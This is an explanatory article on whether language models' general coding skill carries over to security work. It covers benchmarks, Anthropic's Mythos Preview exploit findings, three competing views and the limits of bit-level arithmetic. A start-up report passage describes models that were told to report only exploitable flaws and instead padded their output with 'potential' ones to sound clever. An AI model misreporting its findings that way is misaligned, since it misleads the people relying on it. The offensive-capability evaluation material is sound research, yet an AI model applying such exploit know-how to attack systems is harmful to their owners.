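# Does general coding ability carry over to security programming as language models scale?

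## What counts as general coding, security programming and transfer

Large language models learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, much of it program code. In 2021 the best of them could write short Python functions. The coding agents of 2026, language models with access to files, a command line and other tools, find and fix bugs in large software projects. People who work in computer security also work with code. They write ciphers, take apart suspicious programs and test systems for weaknesses, sometimes at the level of individual bits. It is disputed whether models that get better at ordinary programming improve equally at this work, and forecasts of what AI systems could do in a cyberattack depend on the answer.

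The dispute is partly about words. "Coding" and "security" each cover several activities, and people who agree that ability "carries over" from one to the other may mean different things by that.

### How researchers test general coding ability

General coding ability is how well a model writes, repairs and extends ordinary software, judged by whether the code works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied this criterion in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that they wrote by hand. Each problem has a function's name and inputs, a description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which run the function on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. One problem asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list. The team ran the code instead of comparing its text with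 a reference solution because many different programs do the same job. A common measure of textual similarity gave overlapping scores to correct and incorrect programs.

A model can give a different answer each time, so HumanEval results come as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, the evaluator draws n attempts at each problem, counts the c correct ones and computes

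$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. The expectation is an average over problems. When k is 1, the formula reduces to the share of correct attempts.

Most tasks in APPS, a collection of contest problems with 5,000 test problems, require a complete program that reads an input and prints an answer, whereas HumanEval requires a single function. But working programmers mostly change software that already exists, and the usual test of that is SWE-bench. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), SWE-bench takes real issues (reports of a fault or a missing feature) from real code repositories and uses each project's own tests to decide whether the model has resolved them. Recent papers often use two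 related benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Hybrid-Gym* that these benchmarks centre on single issues, while people also use coding agents to explore unfamiliar code, test software and design its architecture.

All of these tests check a program's behavior on input its author had in mind, but security depends on how it handles input that nobody expected.

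### Three kinds of security task

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or input that uses such a flaw to make the system do something it should not.

Security programming means writing or analysing code for a security purpose. A harmless example is writing a published cipher in Python and comparing its output with the official test values. This requires precision because ciphers shuffle binary digits, for instance by rotating them within a number, and one misplaced digit makes everything after it wrong. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse task, giving models compiled programs, the form that a computer runs, without the original source code. Each program contains one of 48 standard ciphers, stores the key in one of three insecure ways and is compiled at one of three levels of difficulty, which makes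 432 challenges. A model earns 25 points for each of four results: naming the cipher, recovering the key, writing Python code that behaves the same way, and finding the input that the program accepts. GPT-5.4, the best of eight models, averaged 64 points out of 100, counting the best of three attempts. Human experts averaged 92, working only on programs at the hardest level. Weaker models earned a fair number of points for the cipher's name and the key, but far fewer for the Python code and the accepted input.

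Secure code generation means writing ordinary software that contains no exploitable weakness. Suppose a user asks a model for a web page where customers can download their invoices. A page that gives each customer the right invoice passes its functional tests, but if the model left out the check on who is asking, the page will also give that invoice to a stranger. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both the share of solutions that work and the share that work and also pass security tests. The difference between these shares is the functionality-security gap. If 60 programs in 100 work and 35 of those are also secure, the gap is 25 percentage points.

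Researchers who study secure code generation treat it as a separate field from attack. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of secure code generation, excludes work on exploit generation that has no defensive aim. It also distinguishes knowing a security rule from applying it. Models did well on 6,382 questions about secure-coding rules but often failed to apply the same rules in working code. Secure code generation is less clearly separate from security programming. *CIPHER* (2026) has models write cryptographic code, such as a program that encrypts and stores a message, and then checks the code for weaknesses, so the same task belongs to both categories.

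Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in systems and to combine such steps into an attack. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use a standard division of an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Much of that is not programming. An attacker also has to find a way around an unfamiliar network, stay unnoticed and follow a plan over many steps. Rodriguez and colleagues criticise evaluations for concentrating on exploits and neglecting evasion and persistence. Attacks can be tested harmlessly on a cyber range, a practice network built for testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has a range called The Last Ones, where a model's score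 is the share of 32 milestones that it reaches.

The capture-the-flag task, or CTF, falls between the single program and the full range. It is a security exercise in which the player attacks a deliberately weak system to recover a hidden string, the flag, so success is unambiguous. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues) collected 40 such tasks from professional competitions and graded their difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each one, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. However, CTF scores mix security programming with other kinds of task. In the three collections that *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used, 167 of 323 tasks were cryptography or reverse engineering, which is security programming in the form of a puzzle. Organisers also tend to publish tasks afterwards. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compared people and AI agents on two reverse-engineering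 challenges, could not rule out that some models had seen the source code in training.

A model can improve at one of these activities without improving at another. Wang and colleagues trained a model only on examples of secure solutions. It then completed more tasks, but its solutions were not reliably more secure. It seems to have learned how the examples worked but not what made them secure. A similar split appears within offensive work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models use far more computation per task than evaluators usually allow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) kept capturing more flags as its computation limit rose, but on The Last Ones it stopped making progress well before it reached the limit.

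### Time horizons and doubling times

Percentage scores are awkward for forecasting because they stop at 100 and depend on how hard the test is. A time horizon instead measures ability by how long tasks take skilled people. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of one hour means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, not that the model can work for an hour. A model may have different horizons for software and security tasks.

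The doubling time is how long a horizon takes to double. With a doubling time of six months, a one-hour horizon becomes four hours after a year and 16 hours after two. Small differences in doubling time compound, so with a doubling time of four months, the same horizon would reach 64 hours after two years.

### What "carries over" can mean

Scores on coding tests and security tests may simply rise together over the years. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2026 that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the institute's evaluators directed it to.

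Association across models is a stronger claim. It holds if, among models released at about the same time, those that do better at software engineering also solve more security tasks. This comparison controls for release date but not for differences between developers, some of whom have more computing power, better data and larger teams for every kind of training. An association can also mislead about how to improve models. Patir and colleagues found that systems with a better grasp of secure-coding rules wrote code that worked better and was more secure, yet they conclude that showing models more rules would not be enough.

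Transfer, in the strict sense, is causal: an improvement on one kind of task that comes from training or scaling aimed at another kind. For training on general code it has a simple definition. Let M be a model, M′ the same model after additional training on general code, and S the score on a fixed set of security tasks under fixed conditions. Then

$$T = S(M') - S(M)$$

A positive T means that general training improved security performance, zero means there was no transfer, and a negative T means that the training reduced security performance.

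A joint rise in general coding and security scores cannot establish that T is positive, because each new model differs from its predecessor in many ways, some of which may affect security directly. Zhuo and colleagues tested direct training by turning public write-ups of CTF solutions into 9,464 simulated working sessions and training models on them. The average score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on three CTF collections rose from 22.0% to 33.4%. If a developer added such material to a training run along with a lot of software repair, both scores would rise in the same release even if the repair work contributed nothing to security. Conversely, training a model to refuse security requests can hide transfer that has taken place.

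Experiments on a single starting model avoid most of this. Xie and colleagues trained an agent on artificial exercises, such as locating a function in a large codebase, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 25.4 percentage points, although the training contained no tasks of that type. Wang and colleagues found that security training also carried over to general coding, with smaller gains of up to 4.1 points on the same benchmark. Such gains may come from working habits rather than knowledge of code. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) compares one model's attempts at 731 software problems before and after training on office tasks. The trained version ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and wrote much shorter patches. Habits like these could also help in security work, whatever training produced them.

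Clean experiments on transfer from general coding to security, the direction that matters most here, are harder to find. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model specially trained in software repair, and it averaged 12.7% on the CTF collections, compared with 23.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which lacks that training. They conclude that debugging skills do not transfer to security. But the repair model was built from a different model, a coding variant of Qwen2.5, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repair training. After the same CTF training, the two models scored 26.3% and 27.9%. The gap nearly disappeared so quickly that it seems to reflect unhelpful learned behaviour, perhaps a poor response to unfamiliar instructions, more than missing ability. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) repeats the claim that code-centred training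 fails to transfer, citing Zhuo and colleagues.

### Scaling, inference budgets and model generations

Scaling means increasing the number of a model's parameters (the values set during training), the amount of training data or the computation used in training. An inference budget is the computation a trained model may use on one task, often counted in tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. *Context Scaling* (2026) separates the two by holding the model fixed while varying the computation per decision. Each can partly substitute for the other. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a smaller model with a well-allocated budget can beat a larger one on hard reasoning tasks, though this depends on the task and the model's search method.

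The HumanEval paper by Chen and colleagues reports the effects of several of these factors separately. A general model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the problems on the first attempt. After training on public code, a model of that size solved 28.8%, and one with 300 million parameters solved 13.2%. Further training on correct standalone functions raised the larger model's score to 37.7%. Without any more training, the same model found a working solution to 77.5% of the problems when given 100 attempts at each.

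Token budgets affect coding and security scores differently. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget on SWE-Bench Pro from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. On 71 CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, though a gain of one point per tenfold increase in tokens was enough to count as improving. A comparison at one tight budget may therefore understate a model's security ability more than its coding ability. Larger budgets do not always help with defensive work, however. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending, but extra spending did not meaningfully improve results on an exercise in investigating security logs.

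Model generations are successive releases from the same developers. Size, data, training computation and training method may all change from one generation to the next. Many developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward for the result. The reward can directly favour security. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave half a point for code that worked and a full point for code that also passed the security tests. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched inference budgets, which controls for computation at inference but does not separate the effects of the other changes. They found that newer models solved more CTF tasks, more reliably and with fewer tokens, but their analysis cannot attribute the gain to size, data or method.

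Comparing models within one family shows the effect of size more clearly. Zhuo and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Before any CTF training, these models averaged 13.3%, 20.1% and 22.0% across the three collections. On Cybench, the collection from professional competitions, the largest and smallest models each solved two of 40 tasks.

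## Three views on whether security ability follows general coding ability

OpenAI considered this question in 2021 when it assessed the risks of Codex, the code model that its researchers tested on HumanEval. They judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to developing malware. The model was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could write ordinary parts of them. It was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary static analysis tools, which search source code for known patterns without running it. The researchers still expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding flaws that these tools miss, such as a missing check on who may see a page. They were less sure about secure code generation. Codex models of different sizes often chose insecure settings when asked to set up encryption, and a tenfold increase in parameters brought no clear improvement.

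Later models have confirmed the expectation about finding flaws, but people disagree about the reason. Some think security ability is a by-product of general coding skill. Others think it is a separate skill that needs its own training. A third group thinks some parts of security work follow general ability closely while others do not.

### Security ability as a by-product of general skill

The best-known statement of the by-product view came from Anthropic in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained the model to have its security abilities, which they called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They added that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing and exploiting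 vulnerabilities.

The argument has two premises. The first is that security work consists largely of things ordinary programmers also do, such as reading unfamiliar code, running it and working out why it goes wrong. The second is that training that improves these general skills also makes a model better at using them in security work, even without any security training. It follows that each model with better general skills will also be better at attack and defence, whether or not its developer wants that.

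The method Carlini and colleagues used to look for new vulnerabilities supports the first premise. They placed a project and its source code in an isolated environment and gave Claude Code, Anthropic's everyday programming agent, a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check, adding debugging code or using a debugger where necessary. It then wrote a bug report or reported that it had found nothing. A programmer tracking down an ordinary bug does much the same, though with a different goal. The set-up also contained little security expertise. The model itself ranked the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and a second copy checked the finished reports. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also obtained working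 exploits by leaving the model to run overnight.

Thomas Ptacek makes a related argument in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), which holds that before a leading model sees a target, it has already absorbed how large bodies of source code fit together and the documented classes of bug on which exploit developers build. The remaining work is a search in which the model matches code against known kinds of bug, then works out whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. Willison (2026) summarizes the explanation as a combination of built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force.

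Ptacek, unlike Anthropic, attributes models' skill at exploits to the large amount of writing about exploits in their training data. That would make the skill a by-product of broad training data, not of coding ability. If so, a model trained only on software repair, with all the security literature removed, would be much worse at exploits. Under both explanations, security ability arrives without special effort, but only under Anthropic's does it come from progress in ordinary programming.

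Results from Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cast some doubt on the claim that repair and exploitation improve together. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6, its previous model, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. If the same general skills underlie both, it is not obvious why exploitation lagged so far behind and then jumped.

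A defender of the by-product view can answer that an exploit is a long chain of steps, all of which must work. Suppose that it takes ten steps, that the model succeeds at each with probability p, and that the steps are independent. The whole exploit then succeeds with probability

$$P = p^{10}$$

If an exploit takes ten independent steps, it succeeds about 0.6% of the time when each step has a 60% chance of success, and about 35% of the time when each step has a 90% chance. A general improvement that makes each step 1.5 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole exploit nearly sixty times as likely to succeed. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a failed step, but successful exploits can jump suddenly without a sudden jump in the underlying skill or any security training.

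The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that general training is enough by itself. Security programming could share most of its skills with general coding and still require one that general training does not supply. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that general training was enough. The phrase "not explicitly trained" may mean that the training contained no security exercises, or only that nobody set out to produce these particular abilities. Carlini and colleagues describe no experiment that separates the effects of general training from those of security training. A later section covers attempts to test the claim.

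Support from outside the developers is more cautious than press coverage can make it seem. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found it on a par with Mythos Preview, and concluded that such abilities are a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a weaker claim, that if offensive capability is emerging in this way, further increases could follow quickly. The weaker claim suits what the institute could observe. A second developer reaching the same level rules out an accident at one company, but both companies could still have trained their models on security tasks.

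### Security programming as a separate skill

The arguments for the separate-skill view come from several texts, none of which sets it out in full. They share the premise that security programming depends on abilities that ordinary programming rarely exercises. The second premise is that models gain little of an ability that their training rarely exercises. On this view, a model can become much better at writing ordinary software but not improve at security until someone trains it for that.

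The first candidate for such an ability is bit-level precision. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that depends on 32-bit counters, which return to zero after about four billion. OpenBSD compares two of these counters correctly only if they lie within 2³¹ of each other, and a missing check let in values further apart. Python programmers may never meet this problem, because Python's integers grow as large as needed. Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, tested models on this flaw in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. A Mistral model built for code misread the comparison, although it had no trouble with a simpler flaw.

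That result shows that specialising in code does not guarantee this kind of exactness. Strong general models may still have it, since Mythos Preview found the flaw. The models in Fort's test also had to work from the text alone, whereas an agent can run a few lines of code to check how two numbers compare. Some security work does not need such arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues also describe logic bugs, in which every low-level operation is correct but the program permits something it should forbid, such as logging in without a password.

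A second argument is that models can train on vast amounts of working code from the web, but security experts rarely write down how they think. In a 2025 discussion of AI security tools, one participant said that almost nothing online shows security researchers working out which issues matter, and that models would need more such material before longer reasoning could help them. By contrast, *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* says that models have learned from countless CTF write-ups, research papers and conference talks.

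Both can be right, because a write-up mostly records the route that worked. It may leave out the suspicious places the expert checked and dismissed, and the reasons for dismissing them. A model could learn much of this missing material through practice, since a program can often check the result. Carlini and colleagues used a standard tool that detects forbidden memory access, and Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs they had submitted from an earlier model. A developer could reward a model for passing the same kind of check. But that would be security training, so its success would fit the separate-skill view at least as well as the by-product view.

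The third argument starts from the difference between making code work and finding out how it fails. A programmer adding a feature has a description of what it should do and can stop when the tests pass, but someone looking for a vulnerability often has no such description. In early 2025, the founders of a security start-up named three hard parts of this work: navigating a codebase too large for the model to read at once, inferring what the application is supposed to protect, and understanding the code well enough to see where that protection fails. Only the first is clearly part of everyday software engineering.

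Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. For example, it can recognise that a login function is meant to admit only authorised users. If so, the model has acquired much of the skill that the founders thought was missing. However, this evidence is weaker than the evidence on memory errors, because no tool can confirm logic bugs with near-perfect accuracy. The team also gave no details of the web application flaws because they were still unpatched at the time of the announcement.

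#### The start-up report of 2025

The same founders provided the best-known practical evidence for a gap between coding and security. Since June 2024, they had been building a tool to monitor large codebases and do part of the work of human security testers. Within three months, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the team switched to it from GPT-4o, results on their internal tests jumped and the tool described the flaws it found noticeably better. After that, they wrote, progress nearly stopped. Version 3.6 brought a minor gain and version 3.7 an even smaller one. No other new model made a significant difference, including OpenAI's reasoning models. Scores on SWE-bench kept rising during those months, but the tool improved only through the team's own engineering.

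The founders considered three explanations. Developers might have trained the models on the benchmark questions. The benchmarks might be too much like school exams to predict useful work. Or the models might have been capable enough but behaved badly. When told to report only problems that an attacker could exploit, they kept listing "potential" ones, as if to sound clever in conversation.

The report probably doesn't show anything special about security. The founders published no scores, and they said that founders of AI start-ups in other industries had described the same experience, which points to a general gap between benchmark results and practical use. Another practitioner with a similar product had seen much the same pattern, but suspected that his team had not yet learned how to prompt the reasoning models. If so, the models already had the ability and the team had failed to draw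 it out.

The standstill did not last. AISLE says that from mid-2025 its system found 15 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including all 12 in a single security release. *The AIpocalypse* says that in 2025 people mostly asked a chatbot to look for bugs in a file and usually got plausible reports of flaws that nobody could reproduce. It then describes an immense jump in the ability to build exploits within three or four months. The AI Security Institute reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges.

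These results show that the 2025 pause was not a lasting limit. They are weaker evidence against the separate-skill view, which assumes that general training leaves specialized security abilities largely unchanged. If developers noticed the gap and trained models on security exercises to close it, we would expect the later jump under this view too.

### Ability that carries over unevenly

Both views so far treat security ability as one thing. Fort objects that finding and dealing with a vulnerability involves five different tasks:

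- scanning, which means deciding which parts of a large codebase deserve attention;
- detection, or seeing what is wrong with a given piece of code;
- triage, which sorts real and serious flaws from false alarms;
- patching, or correcting the flaw;
- exploit construction, which not every user needs.

He starts from the premises that the effect of a better model varies widely among these tasks, and that a well-designed system can make up for a weaker model by pointing it at the right code and checking its answers. He concludes that no model is best for security in general, and that a company's lasting advantage lies in its system. He treats the model's intelligence as only one input, along with its price, its speed and the expertise built into the system around it. Where detection is easy, a cheap model that reads all the code may find more than an expensive one that can read only some of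 it.

In Fort's tests, small open models recovered much of the published analysis of the flaws Anthropic showcased, and the ranking of the models changed from task to task. Fort acknowledges that he gave the models the vulnerable function directly, sometimes with a hint about where to look, and did not let them use tools or run code. He also did not test scanning, and he calls the results an upper limit on how well the same models would do on a whole codebase.

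A follow-up test shows why it is useful to separate the tasks. Prompted by a reader, Fort gave the models a corrected version of one function, and most of those that had spotted the flaw also reported one in the corrected code. In a codebase of 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, a model that catches all ten but also flags half of the sound functions would produce about 5,000 reports, of which one in 500 would be real. If it flagged only 1% of the sound functions, it would produce about 110 reports, and one in 11 would be real. The model catches every flaw in both cases, but a small team would have time to read its reports only in the second, so cheap scanning of a whole codebase depends on good triage.

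There is wide agreement that building exploits differs from other security tasks. Fort grants that Mythos Preview stands out here, because the small models could reason about an exploit but did not arrive at its most inventive step. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate capabilities, and calls the model a major advance in the second. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine these into complete attacks.

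Even so, Mythos Preview could not always exploit the flaws it found. Carlini and colleagues report that it found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but that it failed to exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered defences. It did exploit flaws that require an existing account on the machine. Anthropic's system card, which documents the model's tests before release, similarly reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network but not one on an industrial control environment.

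Fort's first premise matters most, and his tests support it only in part. Each task uses a single piece of code, and most models were tested on it only once or a few times. With so little material, rankings would change from task to task even if performance on all of them depended on one general ability, because each function has its own peculiarities. Showing that detection and exploit construction scale differently would require many examples of each and a series of models from the same family.

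AISLE also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), Fort founded the company, which combines its own models with open ones that it has trained further on its security expertise. In *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI*, AISLE advertises defence that runs inside the customer's own environment. In October 2026 it announced that it was joining Cohere, which supplies language models. If only the most advanced and restricted models could do security work, AISLE would have much less to sell. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells the advanced models. Fort published the full transcripts of his tests, so others can check them.

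*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* says that sceptics widely cited Fort's results as evidence that Anthropic had greatly exaggerated, but Fort himself writes that Mythos Preview is almost certainly outstandingly capable. AISLE's marketing also goes further than Fort does. *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites IBM's small security models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, which matched or beat much larger general models at linking reported flaws to the right category of weakness. That is an argument for security training, and so for the separate-skill view, but the task is far removed from building an exploit.

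Sources with no product to sell support a milder version of the uneven view. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that simple pattern matching finds some kinds of vulnerability, while automated techniques struggle with those that depend on complex business rules or on many interactions between components. The AI Security Institute observes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. Neither observation shows whether the weak spots persist as models improve, which a forecaster would need to know.

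### Questions that would separate the views

The by-product view is about the cause of security ability and the uneven view is about its pattern, so both could be true. General training might be the cause and still improve detection much earlier than exploit construction. But the by-product view conflicts with the separate-skill view, because the two imply different outcomes if a developer leaves security out of the training. The table lists the result each view implies for five questions that evidence could answer.

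| Question | By-product of general skill | Separate skill | Uneven carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models that program well still make mistakes with exact bit operations when they can run code? | Few, and fewer with each generation | Yes, until someone trains them for it | Yes in some tasks, with little effect on others |
| Do models that write better working code also write more secure code? | Yes, the gap narrows without special effort | Not reliably | For some kinds of weakness only |
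| Among models released at about the same time, do coding scores predict security scores? | Closely | Weakly, once security training is taken into account | Closely for some security tasks and weakly for others |
| Does offensive ability grow as fast as general software ability? | At about the same pace, apart from jumps where long chains of steps begin to succeed | At its own pace, set by investment in security training | At a different pace for each stage of the work |
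| Does training on general code alone raise security scores? | Yes, substantially | Little or not at all | Yes for some stages |

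## Arithmetic and bit operations as a possible limit

The most concrete argument that security programming is a separate skill is that it needs exact low-level arithmetic, which language models often get wrong. Models do make these errors when they work out the arithmetic in text, but a model that can run code can use it to calculate the answer. What most of the evidence shows therefore depends on whether the model could run code.

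### Where security work needs exact bits

Ordinary application code rarely depends on how a computer stores a number. Ciphers and compiled programs do, because they work on a fixed row of binary digits, usually 32 or 64 of them. One consequence is overflow, the return to zero seen in the OpenBSD counters. A row of 32 ones means 4,294,967,295 if the program treats the number as unsigned and −1 if it treats it as signed, so a check for "less than 10" gives opposite answers. Byte order matters too. Most desktop processors store the lowest byte of a number first, so an analyst who finds the bytes 78 56 34 12 in memory has to read them as 0x12345678. (The prefix 0x marks hexadecimal notation, where each digit stands for four bits.)

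Ciphers also use bit operations and modular arithmetic. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so 1100 XOR 1010 is 0110. Applying XOR twice with the same key restores the original data, which makes it useful for encryption. A shift moves all the bits left or right, and a rotation also brings the bits that fall off one end back in at the other. Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after a division, and RSA and similar systems use it on numbers hundreds of digits long.

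Python has no operator for rotation, so a programmer builds a 32-bit left rotation from two shifts:

$$\text{ROTL}(x, r) = \big((x \ll r)\ \text{OR}\ (x \gg (32 - r))\big)\ \text{AND}\ \text{0xFFFFFFFF}$$

The left shift moves every bit up by r places, the right shift moves the top r bits to the bottom, and OR combines the two results. AND with a mask of 32 ones then clears everything above the lowest 32 bits. For example, if x is 0x80000001, which has a one at each end and zeros between, and r is 1, the left shift gives 0x100000002, the right shift gives 1, and OR gives 0x100000003. The mask removes the leading digit, leaving the correct result, 0x00000003. An unsigned 32-bit variable in C would drop the extra bit automatically, but Python keeps it, so a programmer who forgets the mask gets 0x100000003.

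The stray bit does more damage as the calculation goes on:

| Step | With the mask | Without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0x80000001 | 0x80000001 |
| Rotate left by 1 | 0x00000003 | 0x100000003 |
| XOR with 0x00000001 | 0x00000002 | 0x100000002 |
| Rotate left by 1 | 0x00000004 | 0x200000006 |

Masking only at the end does not fix this. The second rotation has already carried the stray bit back into the lowest 32 bits of the last result, which are 0x00000006 instead of 0x00000004. A real cipher repeats such steps many times, so its final output looks nothing like the correct one.

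### Calculating in text

A language model writes digits as it writes words, one token at a time. One token may cover several digits, so the model may not receive the five bits of 11000 as separate items. The model also does a fixed amount of computation per token, however long the problem is. If it has to answer at once, it must do every step within that fixed amount. Writing down intermediate results lets it do more computation, but each result then depends on all the earlier ones.

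Researchers often study this with parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is the XOR of all the bits, and a programmer can compute it in one line. *Your Context Is Not an Array* (Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic, 2024) trained three small models, with 350 to 560 million parameters, on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 60. Every bit was a separate token, which rules out tokenisation as the cause of any failure. The models still failed on longer strings, even when they wrote out the running parity after the input. They handled the longer strings when each running result was placed directly beside the next bit, or when matching random words were added as labels in front of each bit and its result.

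The models struggled to find the right bit, say number 37 in a row of 60, rather than to compute the XOR itself. This was because they had learned to look up earlier text by content rather than position. These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so the experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than about what current models can do.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, without tools and measured its zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which it gets every instance right. The horizon for parity was four bits, because the model answered that the five-bit string 11000 contains an odd number of ones. For multiplication it was 126, since the model gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414.

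A horizon of 126 is better than it sounds, because the model got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right before that first error, and the prompt asked for only the integer, with no working. But one wrong bit is enough to ruin a cipher, so even rare errors matter for this kind of work.

Larger models make fewer such errors when doing arithmetic in text. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, Sato found that the share of products of numbers up to 99 that the models got right rose from 55.0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 98.6% at 72 billion, and the horizon rose from 0 to 42. The smallest model answered 2 for 1 × 1, while the 32-billion-parameter model answered 1,006 for 34 × 29, which is 986, the kind of mistake a person might make when carrying. Sato interprets this change as a shift from memorised answers towards a procedure. Even models that are nearly always right still make scattered errors.

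Li (2025), in *Reasoning*, makes a more sweeping claim about XOR that deserves less weight. The study gave GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1 sequences of 2,048 bits. For each bit, the model had to choose whether to XOR it into a running value or skip it, so that the value matched a target at the end and at about 20 checkpoints on the way. Neither model completed any task, and Li concludes that language models cannot do systematic search whatever their size. However, 37% to 42% of the responses were refusals, which are weak evidence about ability. The task is also much easier than Li believes. Li presents a proof that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. But the running value is only one bit, so a short program can go through the sequence once, note which of the two values are reachable at each position, and read off a solution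 at the end. A model that refuses to write out 2,048 decisions by hand may still be able to write that program.

### Writing the calculation as code

Suppose that one round of a cipher takes 20 operations and that the cipher runs for 64 rounds. A model that works through it in text has to perform 1,280 operations. A model that writes a program has to write the 20 operations once, inside a loop. If each operation comes out right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chances that everything is right are

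$$0.999^{1280} \approx 0.28 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$$

The numbers are assumed, but they show how the same accuracy per step can mean failure in one setting and near-certain success in the other.

The 28% is the chance that every step is right, which is not always the chance that the final answer is right. In a parity calculation two errors cancel each other. As *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) shows, the result is wrong only if an odd number of steps go wrong. With m independent steps and an error rate of ε per step, the chance of a correct final bit is

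$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)^m}{2}$$

With the numbers above, this comes to 54%, barely better than a coin toss. Errors in a cipher almost never cancel, because each one changes many later bits, so 28% is the better estimate for ciphers.

Better models can work through more steps without running code. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) defines a model's horizon length as the number of steps at which its chance of making no errors drops below a threshold, usually one half. If the steps are independent, 99.9% accuracy per step gives a horizon of about 690 steps, and 99.99% gives about 6,900. A model that makes a tenth of the errors can therefore work through ten times as many steps, but a program with a loop can carry out those extra steps even if the model is no more accurate.

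Errors in code are also easier to find and fix than errors in text calculations. A model that makes a mistake in a text calculation may make it in a different place the next time, which makes the fault hard to locate. A missing mask in code produces the same wrong output on every run, and for a published cipher, checking against the official test values reveals it at once. The model can then correct the line and try again, so the 98% figure is too low for an agent that tests its work.

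However, a model may not use a tool it has. Sato points out that a model may do a small sum itself because calling a calculator seems unnecessary, and that it can also misuse the result of a call. The model also has to work out what the 20 operations are before it can write them, often from compiled code, which is not written for human readers.

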